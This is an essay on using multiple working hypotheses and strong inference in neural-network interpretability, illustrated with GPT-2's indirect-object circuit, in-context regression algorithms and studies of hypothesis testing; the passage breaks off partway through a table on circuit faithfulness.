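# Strong inference and multiple working hypotheses in neural network interpretability

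## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the calculations inside it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. In practice, researchers take one narrow behaviour at a time and propose a mechanism for it, meaning the internal computation that produces it. Each proposal is a hypothesis, so two well-known pieces of advice on scientific method apply to it. The geologist T. C. Chamberlin urged scientists in 1890 to work on several explanations at once, and the physicist John Platt urged them in 1964 to run experiments that rule some of those explanations out. To follow either piece of advice, researchers need to know what each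 explanation asserts. Explanations of neural networks usually assert both that the computation happens in certain parts of the network and that it follows a certain algorithm.

### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Some of the numbers, the weights, are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. The calculation runs in stages, or layers, each using the results of earlier ones.

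A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this in twelve layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds its output to it. Components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer, 144 in all.

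An attention head at a given position computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get a larger share of the head's attention. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its share and adds the result to the residual stream. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it copies, and a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other.

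### The indirect object identification circuit

One explanation of GPT-2 small's behaviour became a standard test case. It concerns the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built many such prompts from 15 sentence templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. Over more than 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time.

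A simple algorithm could produce this behaviour by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out this algorithm. Researchers call such a subset of a network's components and connections a circuit. The table follows the order in which information flows through the circuit. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

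| Heads | Name | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Induction Heads | Record the same thing by way of the word after the first "John" |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition Heads | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
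| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Mover Heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy the answer when the regular Name Movers are out of action |

The list leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not try to explain. But the model depends on them. When every MLP after the first layer was switched off, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, so John had the higher logit on average.

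### Where the computation happens and what it is

The table's first column contains claims about location, and its third contains claims about function. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the two components of any mechanistic explanation, the "where" and the "what", and sorts research by which comes first. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place that might implement it. Wang and colleagues mostly took the first approach, tracing influence backwards from the output and then assigning a role to each group of heads.

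Evidence about where a network performs a computation can leave open which algorithm it uses. Wang and colleagues introduce their task by describing the right answer as the name that is not the subject of the last clause. On their prompts, this rule always gives the same answer as the rule about repeated names, and a list of 26 heads is not evidence for one rule over the other.

The two rules give different results when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the prompt. An algorithm that discards repeated names would then have no name left to output, but GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 89% of the time. When Nainani and colleagues ran a new circuit search on these prompts, they recovered the same 26 heads, with ten connections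 added to the original 110. The claim about where the computation happens therefore held up, but the claim about what is computed, at least as originally stated, did not. Repetition does affect the model, however. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried similar sentences, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%.

Researchers also revise the roles they assign to components while keeping the same components in the circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still uses the published circuit as a test bed, but it calls head 10.7, labeled a Negative Name Mover in 2022, a "copy-suppression head".

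### What the standard tests can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To probe for repetition in the Mary and John example, a researcher could record activations at the last name in many sentences, some with a repeated name and some without, and train the classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that any later component uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers of earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies train the same probe on random labels for comparison.

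Ablation removes or overwrites a component's output to see what changes. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues instead used each head's average output over sentences with three different names, of the form "Gary and Nora … Naomi". This average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the grammar, but erases which name is which and whether one of them repeats. If performance collapses, the network was relying on the component. If performance holds, the network may still have been relying on it, because other components can compensate. With all three Name Mover Heads ablated, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a similar result in five of six language models, using small sets of directions in the activations instead of heads. Performance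 stayed well above chance when such a set was removed at either the repeated name or the final word, and fell to roughly chance when both were removed.

In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. This can show what information a component carries as well as that it matters. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. They built prompts that reversed one signal or the other and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into runs on the original ones. The logit difference started at 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the identity reversed, to −0.99 with the position reversed, and to −3.16 with both. A simple sum fits these results to within about 7% of the starting value:

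logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each signal counts as +1 in its original state and −1 when reversed. Position thus matters more than twice as much as identity. A refinement, path patching, confines the change to one route through the network, and Wang and colleagues used it to work out which heads act on which.

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, picks a place in the network that supposedly holds one of them, and works out what the algorithm would output if that variable took its value from a second input. The researcher then patches the activation from the second input into that place and checks whether the network's output matches the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates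 the procedure with the sums 17+25 and 30+47. If the variable is the carried digit, which is one in the first sum and zero in the second, patching from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The position experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads amounts to a test of this sort. If their output represents the position of the repeated name, then reversing it should make the model answer John, and on average it did. This test bears more directly on the "what" than the others so far. But agreement between prediction and result supports every algorithm that predicts the same outputs under the same swaps. Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible algorithms with perfect scores in very small networks.

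Faithfulness scores measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares what is left with the intact model:

faithfulness = logit difference of the circuit ÷ logit difference of the full model

For the 26 heads this gives 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%. The figure is less decisive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues report that a cruder circuit with half as many heads did about as well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on how the ablation is done, for instance whether it overwrites whole heads or only the connections between them.

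On sentences with two repeated names, the original circuit scored 1.285, and with a third "Mary" in the prompt it scored 2.586, far better than the model it was supposed to reproduce. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the test's ablation, which had cut every route into the Duplicate Token Heads except the one from the second "John" and so left the circuit no other name to suppress.

### An explanation nobody wrote down

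Head 7.9 is one of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Its role in the proposed algorithm suggests that it attends to the second "John" because that name is a repeat. A rival hypothesis, invented here for illustration, is that the head attends to the most recent name, whether or not that name has occurred before. Under both hypotheses, the head passes whatever earlier heads have recorded at the position it attends to on to the Name Movers.

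In all 15 templates the repeated name is also the most recent one, so the head's attention to the second "John" fits either account. A probe for repetition at that position would succeed under both. Patching in the head's output from a sentence with three different names should also hurt performance under both. Under the first account, there is no repeated name for the head to attend to. Under the rival, the head attends to a third name, which has no record of repetition to pass on. Reversing the position signal should change the answer to "John" under either account. The faithfulness score must be the same too, because the circuit contains the same head under both.

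One experiment in the appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* comes closer. It altered the keys that the S-Inhibition Heads match at the second "John", and several heads that respond to repetition affected the result, some raising the logit difference and others lowering it. So repetition probably has some influence on where the four heads attend, but how much it influences head 7.9 is unclear. Wang and colleagues list the S-Inhibition Heads' attention patterns among what they do not understand.

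The two accounts make different predictions when the prompt has "Mary was happy" in the middle. Both names are now repeated, so a head that attends to repeated names should divide its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while a head that attends to the most recent name should still attend to "John". Nainani and colleagues measured attention on such prompts for other reasons. Head 7.9 attended predominantly to "John", as the invented rival account predicts, while head 8.6, which is also labelled an S-Inhibition Head and assigned the same role, split its attention about equally. The first account of head 7.9 could still be right if the signal of repetition is stronger at "John" than at "Mary", and at least one Induction Head does favour "John" in these sentences. Wang and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary" on such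 prompts, but they had not written down a second account of head 7.9 that they could test against that observation.

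## Chamberlin's multiple working hypotheses and Platt's strong inference

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, Chamberlin argued that scientists overlook alternative explanations mainly because they grow fond of their first. He read the paper to the Society of Western Naturalists in October 1889, when he was president of the University of Wisconsin, and the journal *Science* printed it in February 1890. In 1897 he published a shorter version confined to geology. The 1890 text also covers teaching and public affairs, and much of it concerns the investigator's habits.

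### How a guess becomes a ruling theory

An investigator with a ruling theory already has the explanation and looks for facts to support it. Chamberlin thought that people drift into this by stages. Someone explains a new phenomenon after a hasty first look, then extends the explanation to similar phenomena for the sake of consistency. It grows into a general theory that still rests only on the first look. They hold the theory tentatively and feel that they are being careful, but they already feel a "parental affection" for it. This affection leads them to dwell on facts that fit and neglect facts that don't. Without meaning to, they bend the theory to suit the facts and the facts to suit the theory, until the theory seems to them overwhelmingly established.

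Chamberlin wrote that holding a theory provisionally, however long one does so, does not justify a conviction while the investigation remains partial. By that standard, describing a circuit as preliminary adds nothing to the evidence for it.

Some scientists of the previous generation had tried to solve the problem by banning theories and collecting facts. Chamberlin thought this made research lifeless, because the wish to explain things gives facts their value. Others adopted a single working hypothesis, an explanation that guided what they looked at next. He considered this an improvement but an unstable one, because people become attached to a hypothesis as easily as to a theory. A single hypothesis also draws attention to one line of inquiry at the expense of others that may matter as much.

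Chamberlin's own method was to consider every rational explanation of the phenomenon and develop every tenable one. The investigator becomes "the parent of a family of hypotheses" and so has no reason to favour one of them. Each hypothesis also suggests its own tests, and an observation that looks trivial under one may be important under another. For example, the attention from GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition Heads to a repeated "Mary" became informative about head 7.9 only once there were two hypotheses about that head to compare.

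Chamberlin admitted that his method had several drawbacks. People can put only one line of thought into words at a time, so those who think along several at once find their reasoning hard to express and tend to say little. Students would rather learn that glaciers scooped out the Great Lakes than estimate the contributions of three different processes. In practical affairs, someone who responds to every scrap of evidence may swing from one policy to another and do worse than a person who sticks to an inferior policy. Chamberlin compared such a mind to a chemist's balance, which is too delicate for weighing coarse goods.

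### The Great Lakes basins

The lakes were also his main example. Geologists disagreed about what had made the basins. Some pointed to river valleys that predated the ice age and were later blocked at their outlets, some to the great lobes of ice that had filled the basins and gouged them deeper, and some to a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought the evidence showed that all three had happened and that none was enough by itself. The task was therefore to find out how much each had contributed, and whether anything else had too.

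Part of the trouble is that people state such hypotheses ambiguously. "Ice made the basins" can mean that ice alone made them or that ice helped. Evidence of older river valleys refutes the first claim but not the second. If neither side says which claim it means, supporters of ice and supporters of rivers can argue for years, each with good evidence. Chamberlin also warned that people who find one cause tend to stop looking for others, even if that cause is minor. Ablation studies of neural networks can lead to the same mistake, because a drop in performance shows that a component takes part in a behaviour but not that it is the main cause.

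### Platt's four steps

John Platt was a professor of biophysics and physics at the University of Chicago. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, set out to explain why some sciences, above all molecular biology and high-energy physics, were advancing much faster than others, perhaps ten times as fast. He believed that the main reason was a method of reasoning. Its elements went back to Francis Bacon in the seventeenth century, and every scientist used them now and then. In the fast fields, he claimed, people used them "formally and explicitly and regularly". He numbered the steps in an unusual way to show that they form a loop:

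- Step 1: think of alternative hypotheses.
- Step 2: design a crucial experiment, meaning one whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of the hypotheses, as nearly as possible.
- Step 3: carry out the experiment so that the result is clean.
- Step 1′: start again, with new or more detailed hypotheses about the possibilities that remain.

The crucial experiment in step 2 is a separating experiment, because it can rule out a hypothesis only if the rival hypotheses predict different outcomes.

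Platt compared repeating these steps to climbing a tree. Each experiment is a fork, and the result decides which branch to take. Chemistry students follow a ready-made tree when they identify an unknown substance. They add a reagent, then choose the next one based on the colour of any precipitate. Researchers have to invent the forks as they go. Platt reported that the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge would have the latest result on the top line, followed by two or three possible explanations or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and then experiments that could narrow down these possibilities.

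One of Platt's examples came from James Watson and Crick's 1953 proposal that DNA is a double helix, which raised the question of whether the two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made their DNA denser than normal, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. If the old strands stayed together, the next generation should have contained some heavy DNA and some light DNA. Meselson and Stahl found only DNA of intermediate density, as expected if every molecule had one old strand and one new. This excluded the hypothesis that the strands stay together, but not a third possibility, which Platt does not mention, that the old material breaks up and spreads through both strands. That possibility also predicts intermediate density after one generation, but a single, lighter density after two. After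 two generations, Meselson and Stahl instead found two densities, one intermediate and one light.

An older example is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, each with one hydrogen atom attached. Nineteenth-century chemists wanted to know whether single and double bonds alternate around the ring or whether all six bonds are equivalent. They couldn't see the bonds, so they counted the distinct compounds they could make by replacing two of the hydrogens with two different chemical groups. The first group can go on any carbon, which leaves five places for the second. If the bonds are equivalent, the places to the left of the first group mirror those to its right, so there are only three distinct compounds. If the bonds alternate, the neighbour across a double bond differs from the neighbour across a single bond, and the next two carbons round the ring differ in the same way, so there are five.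 With two identical groups, an alternating ring would give four. Chemists found three compounds with different groups, as expected if the bonds are equivalent.

Platt admired this test because it needed counting rather than precise measurement. But it excludes less than he suggests. August Kekulé, who had proposed the ring, also suggested that the single and double bonds might keep swapping places. If they swapped fast enough, chemists would also find three compounds.

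Thinking of alternative hypotheses may be easier than it sounds. At a biophysics conference in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard told the audience that they could spend fifty years on badly chosen experiments. If they stopped and thought about how cells could possibly make proteins, he said, they would find "only about 5 different ways, not 50", and a few experiments would distinguish them. The number of experiments needed also depends on how many hypotheses each one eliminates. If each experiment eliminates one, five hypotheses need at most four experiments and fifty need up to forty-nine. If each eliminates about half, five hypotheses need at most three experiments and fifty need six. Well-chosen experiments can therefore make a long list manageable, provided that the true explanation is on it.

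Platt also recommended a private test, which he called "The Question". A scientist should ask what experiment could disprove a theory, or what hypothesis an experiment disproves. He describes a chemistry professor who explained to his class why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that it was actually shorter, the professor explained that just as easily. Because he could explain either result, his explanations ruled out neither. The Question is also useful for faithfulness scores, since a high score counts against the hypothesis that the circuit has little to do with the task, but not against either account of head 7.9.

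### Exclusion and apportionment

Platt presented Chamberlin's method as support for his own. He argued that scientists resist disproof when each has a single hypothesis to defend, and that if everyone holds several, the contest is between ideas rather than people. He quoted Chamberlin's 1897 version on scientists' parental affection for their own theories and on the variety of tests that several hypotheses suggest, but quoted nothing about several causes acting together.

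For Platt, science progresses by eliminating hypotheses, and any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure. Chamberlin also expected some hypotheses to fail, but he thought several would often survive because several causes would turn out to be involved. The investigator would then have to work out how much each cause contributed to the result. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) complain that scientists have often forgotten or misrepresented his core message, and they single out his attention to complexity as valuable to ecologists today.

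Chamberlin and Platt also differ about measurement. Platt holds that most great scientific issues are qualitative and that a close numerical fit is valuable only because it excludes alternatives. Even a close fit may not exclude the alternatives that matter. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later one, for example, predict exactly the same value for a basic constant of atomic spectra. Chamberlin's apportionment requires measurement, since stating how much of a lake basin the ice dug out involves estimating a quantity.

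Which approach is right depends on whether the hypotheses can be true together. Two strands of DNA either separate or stay together, at least in a given cell division. But rivers, ice and a bending crust can all shape the same basin, so it would have been a mistake to assume that only one of them explained the Great Lakes. Fudge, a biologist who gives Platt's paper to every new member of his laboratory, makes the assumption behind strong inference explicit in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*. He writes that once researchers have a handful of reasonable explanations, the work starts to feel like a detective story "if we assume that one hypothesis is correct and the others are wrong".

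Neural networks raise both kinds of question: those settled by excluding hypotheses and those about how much each cause contributes. Whether head 7.9 attends to the repeated name or to the most recent name seems to be the first kind. Nainani and colleagues used sentences that distinguish the two accounts, and step 1′ would be to test the version of the repetition account that survived, in which the repetition signal is stronger at the most recent name. The head may also respond to both properties, in which case the question is partly how much each contributes.

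The signal that the S-Inhibition Heads pass to later heads is a clearer case of apportioning an effect among several causes. Wang and colleagues found in a patching experiment that both the position and the identity of the repeated name mattered, with position accounting for roughly 70% of the combined effect. A researcher trying to exclude one of the two explanations might have tested position, found a large effect and dropped identity.

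Shares like these make sense only if the separate effects roughly add up. The 5% drop from ablating the Name Mover Heads does not mean that they normally account for 5% of the performance, because their backups hide most of the effect. If either of two parts can do a job alone, the job fails only when both are removed, so neither part has a fixed share.

Apportionment is also weak because the claim that "both mechanisms contribute, in some proportion" fits almost any result, like the chemistry professor's explanations. The claim becomes testable if a researcher specifies the proportions in advance, or measures them on one set of inputs and uses them to predict results on another.

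### Does strong inference explain why some sciences move fast?

Platt's historical claim is separate from his advice, and he supports it mostly with examples. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that he never shows that the successful sciences used the method more often than the others. They add that closer study of some of his cases does not support his account of them, and that he ignores important advances that scientists made in other ways. Their other objections are to the method itself, including that nobody can list every alternative and that no experiment is logically conclusive.

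The objection about frequency is the most damaging, and Platt's own text supports it. Platt concedes that crucial experiments "can be found in every field", and says that molecular biologists differ from other scientists in how systematically they practise and teach the method. Testing this claim about frequency would require counting how often scientists in fast and slow fields list alternatives and try to exclude them. Platt instead offers as evidence the Cambridge blackboards, the style of some published papers and a number of famous successes.

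Even a count would not show whether strong inference makes a field progress quickly. Some fields may have questions with a few clear answers, which would make strong inference easy and progress quick. Platt mentions rival explanations at the start of his paper, including how tractable a subject is, how good its researchers are and how much money they have, but calls them "important but inadequate". Later he says that the method took hold partly because of the nature of the fields, since experiments with particle accelerators cost so much that physicists had to think hard beforehand. He therefore had several hypotheses about why some sciences progress quickly, but he neither excluded the alternatives to strong inference nor estimated how much each contributed.

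Platt's best evidence comes from the career of Louis Pasteur. Every two or three years Pasteur took up a new problem, such as the diseases of wine or of silkworms, in a field where others knew far more than he did. Platt writes that within months he solved problems they had failed to solve. Because Pasteur and these experts worked on the same problems, the difficulty of the subject cannot explain the difference. But Pasteur differed from them in more than method, and a single exceptional scientist is weak evidence of what the method would do for others.

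Platt's leading case from physics stands up better, at least as an example of the value of stating an alternative. Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature are the same when left and right are swapped, a principle called conservation of parity. By 1956 they were puzzling over two particles that seemed identical but decayed in ways that parity conservation did not allow for a single particle. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang asked whether parity might fail in the weak interactions responsible for such decays, and they suggested experiments to test this. Platt writes that Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of an experiment over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight and had found by four in the morning that parity was not conserved.

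Franklin (2005) explains that experiments from the late 1920s and early 1930s also show, in retrospect, that parity is not conserved. No physicist, including the experimenters, recognised this until after the discovery in the 1950s. This supports Platt's remark that the phenomena had been waiting for somebody to state the alternative.

Stating the hypothesis was not enough, however. In a recollection published by Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann describes lecturing in Moscow in May 1956 on several explanations of the puzzle, one of which was that weak interactions do not conserve parity. According to a history from San José State University, he had presented a list of approaches at an earlier conference, where Yang said he had looked into the failure of parity without reaching a conclusion. Lee and Yang worked out only after that conference that parity might hold in the strong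 interactions that create the particles and fail in the weak ones through which they decay. From this version, experimenters could see where to look. The physicists had done something like step 1 months before anyone completed step 2.

A different example from physics turned out to be wrong. One branch of a theory of particles predicted a particle with a third of the electron's charge, and since experiments had not found one, Platt wrote that "this branch must be rejected". Physicists now accept that such particles, called quarks, exist. The searches failed because quarks do not occur on their own. The rejection relied on the false auxiliary assumption that such a particle could be found in isolation.

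The discovery of the double helix shows that scientists can make an important advance without a crucial experiment. Science 2.0's *Strong inference and distinction between soft and hard science part II* points out that the researchers had a simple choice between two strands and three, but no single experiment settled it. Watson and Crick relied on quantitative information from several sources, chiefly Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work. This suggests that molecular biology moved fast for reasons besides strong inference, though it does not contradict Platt's account of Meselson and Stahl, which begins after the structure was known.

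Davis (2006) partly defends Platt's paper in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*. Davis accepts that Platt idealised certain fields and made mistakes about history and philosophy, but regards the paper as more an inspirational tract than a formal methodology, which would mean that both critics and admirers have taken it too seriously. The paper's tone supports this reading, and Platt himself says that his particular conclusions may not be correct. But he also calls strong inference an absolute standard for judging scientific effectiveness and suggests that government agencies could use The Question to decide whom to fund, and those claims need evidence. Davis's reading is a good reason to keep Platt's advice while setting his history aside, but it leaves open whether the advice works.

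### Experiments on people who test hypotheses

Psychologists have tested the advice more directly by giving people something to discover and telling some of them to consider several hypotheses. Doing so did not always help. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment that compared people who ran strong tests, in Platt's sense, with people who ran simple tests of a single false hypothesis. The people who tested the single hypothesis were much more likely to discover the truth or come close to it.

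That sounds paradoxical, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose an experimenter has a secret rule for sequences of three numbers and reveals that 2-4-6 obeys it. The rule is "even numbers in rising order". A player considers two hypotheses, "numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers". To separate them, the player tries 1-2-7, which fits only the second. The experimenter says no, so the player rejects "any rising numbers" and keeps "numbers rising by two", which is also wrong. A player who considers only "numbers rising by two" might try another example of it, such as 1-3-5. The experimenter again says no, which refutes the hypothesis. This test could not have separated the two hypotheses, since both predict a yes, but it refutes both.

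How well a strategy works therefore depends on how the player's guesses relate to the truth, which the player cannot know in advance. McDonald concludes that there is no logical basis for ranking strong tests above simple ones in general. The same argument rules out the opposite ranking, so the experiment he reviews does not show that single hypotheses are better. He does insist that passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the test could have refuted it. His argument therefore does not undermine The Question, because a scientist can say what would disprove a hypothesis without having a rival to it.

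The psychologist Peter Wason first used number rules of this kind in 1960, and they are now a standard laboratory task. Freedman (1992), in *Scientific Induction*, gave the task to 120 students at Michigan Technological University. They worked alone or in groups of four, and stated either one hypothesis or two before each test, which made four conditions with twelve individuals or twelve groups in each. The rule was "any three different numbers", which is hard to find because many narrower guesses also fit 2-4-6.

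| | One hypothesis | Pair of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences tried, on average | 16.13 | 10.49 |
| Different hypotheses proposed | 5.38 | 9.08 |
| Tests per hypothesis | 3.93 | 1.20 |

Stating a pair of hypotheses did not significantly raise the chance of finding the rule, though with only twelve cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants who succeeded with pairs did need fewer sequences, 9.56 on average compared with 12.57 for the others who succeeded. Freedman concludes that considering several hypotheses makes discovery more efficient but not more likely. That efficiency would be more valuable if each experiment took a year, as in Szilard's warning, than it is to a researcher who can run thousands of activation patches in an afternoon.

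Groups found the rule significantly more often than individuals did. When they had a pair of hypotheses, 75% of groups' tests distinguished between the two, compared with 48% of individuals' tests. Freedman suggests that people working alone struggle to keep more than one hypothesis in mind. If so, Platt's method may work as much because colleagues argue at a blackboard as because they follow a logical tree.

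Earlier experiments that Freedman reviews had mixed results. Encouraging people to use several hypotheses made them worse at the task in one experiment and better in two others. In an experiment McDonald published in 1990, the encouragement helped only when the true rule was narrower than the person's first guess.

Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt used a task closer to real research, in which twenty science students tried to discover the laws of motion of a simulated universe. Students told to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than students given no such instructions. The sample was small, and the instructions combined two pieces of advice, so the comparison cannot show which one worsened performance.

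None of these experiments tested Platt's claim about scientists who have practised the method for years and know their subject well. Freedman's task also had a single correct rule, so it could not show whether holding several hypotheses helps people recognise when something has several causes. That was the advantage Chamberlin valued most in the case of the lakes.

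## How to list the rival mechanisms

Platt's first step is to think of alternative hypotheses, which he left largely to the scientist's ingenuity. Interpretability researchers can also find rivals to the favoured explanation by considering the task the network performs, the inputs they tested it on and how their own methods work. Language models can propose hypotheses too. Even a thorough search will miss some possibilities, so the list also needs an entry for mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

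### Algorithms that solve the task

When a task has several known methods, each is a candidate for what the network does. A well-studied example is linear regression in context. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the regression version, researchers train a transformer (the same type of network as GPT-2) on prompts made of numerical examples. Each example pairs a list of numbers x with an output y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, sometimes with random noise added. The coefficients w in the sum change from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new x, and the transformer has to predict its y.

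To do this well, the transformer needs something like an estimate of w, and statisticians have several ways to get one. In the table, each row of X is an example input, and y holds the corresponding outputs.

| Method | How it estimates the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Least squares | Finds the best fit to the examples directly: w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy |
| Ridge regression | Does the same but pulls w towards zero, by an amount that depends on λ: w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy |
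| Gradient descent | Starts from w = 0 and takes repeated small steps that reduce the error: w ← w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw) |
| Preconditioned gradient descent | Replaces the step size η with a matrix P that rescales the step: w ← w + PXᵀ(y − Xw) |
| Newton's iteration | Repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse (XᵀX)⁻¹: M ← 2M − M(XᵀX)M, then w = MXᵀy |

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares. Each algorithm matched the transformers closely under different conditions, depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data. The paper also proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression.

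Other researchers argued that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, with each layer performing one step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) rejects this and argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error, as Newton's method does. As *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes the comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each layer of a 12-layer transformer and compared the results with successive steps of each algorithm. The transformer was closer to Newton's iteration than to gradient descent.

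Layer-by-layer comparison can separate gradient descent from Newton's iteration because they converge at different speeds. If the error in w on a prompt starts at one half and each step of gradient descent halves it, three steps reduce it to 1/16. Newton's iteration squares the error at each step, so three steps reduce it to 1/256. But preconditioned gradient descent can also be fast. If P equals (XᵀX)⁻¹, a single step from zero reaches the least-squares answer. Fast improvement from layer to layer is therefore stronger evidence against plain gradient descent than against its preconditioned versions.

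A proof that transformers can run an algorithm is enough to put the algorithm on the list, but it is weak evidence that a trained network uses it. For example, one published construction for Newton's iteration needs 13 layers per step, so a 12-layer transformer could not complete a single step that way. If such a transformer follows Newton's iteration, it must use a more compact implementation.

The entries also have to answer the same question. Ridge regression specifies which w to find, while gradient descent is a way of finding one, so a network could use gradient descent to approximate the ridge solution. A network could also select an algorithm to suit the examples in the prompt, as the transformers constructed in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) do.

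The list also depends on the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, explains that ridge regression is the statistically natural method if both the coefficients and the noise follow a bell curve. If only a few coefficients are nonzero, the natural method is to identify them. If the outputs come from a decision tree, the natural method is to split the inputs repeatedly into groups. A network may also use an algorithm that few people would have written down, as researchers found with small networks trained on modular addition.

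### Simpler features in the data

Researchers who believe that a component responds to some property have usually tested it on inputs where other properties vary with that one, as recency does with repetition in Wang and colleagues' templates. They can find rival explanations of this kind without any knowledge of algorithms by listing everything else that distinguishes inputs with the property from inputs without it, such as length, topic or wording.

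A cruder property can explain a probe's accuracy without matching the supposed property perfectly. If the cruder property agrees with the label on 90% of the inputs, a probe that detects only that property will be 90% accurate. A researcher who reports 88% accuracy and compares it with the 50% expected from guessing has not ruled out this rival.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases of misleading interpretability results. In one, individual neurons in the language model BERT falsely appeared to encode a concept. In another, probes detected features that the network did not use. The activations had merely carried them over from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer.

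Méloux and colleagues also tested an inherited feature. Earlier researchers had found that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name, which suggests that the model has something like a map. But names contain hints about location, since places whose names start with "San" are not spread evenly over the globe. Méloux and colleagues kept the embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised the weights of every later layer, 20 times. Probes on the embeddings alone did far better than guessing. Probes on the trained model's final layers did better than those on the randomised versions, so the hints in the names explain only part of the result.

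### Several mechanisms under one task label

To find a circuit, researchers usually build a dataset for one task, run an automated search for the connections that matter most on average, and interpret the result as the mechanism for that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this assumes the network handles every example in the same way. The rival hypothesis is that the network handles some examples of a task, such as addition, differently from others.

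They first checked whether a standard search would reveal a mixture by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. The table gives faithfulness scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with all the circuit's components ablated.

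| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
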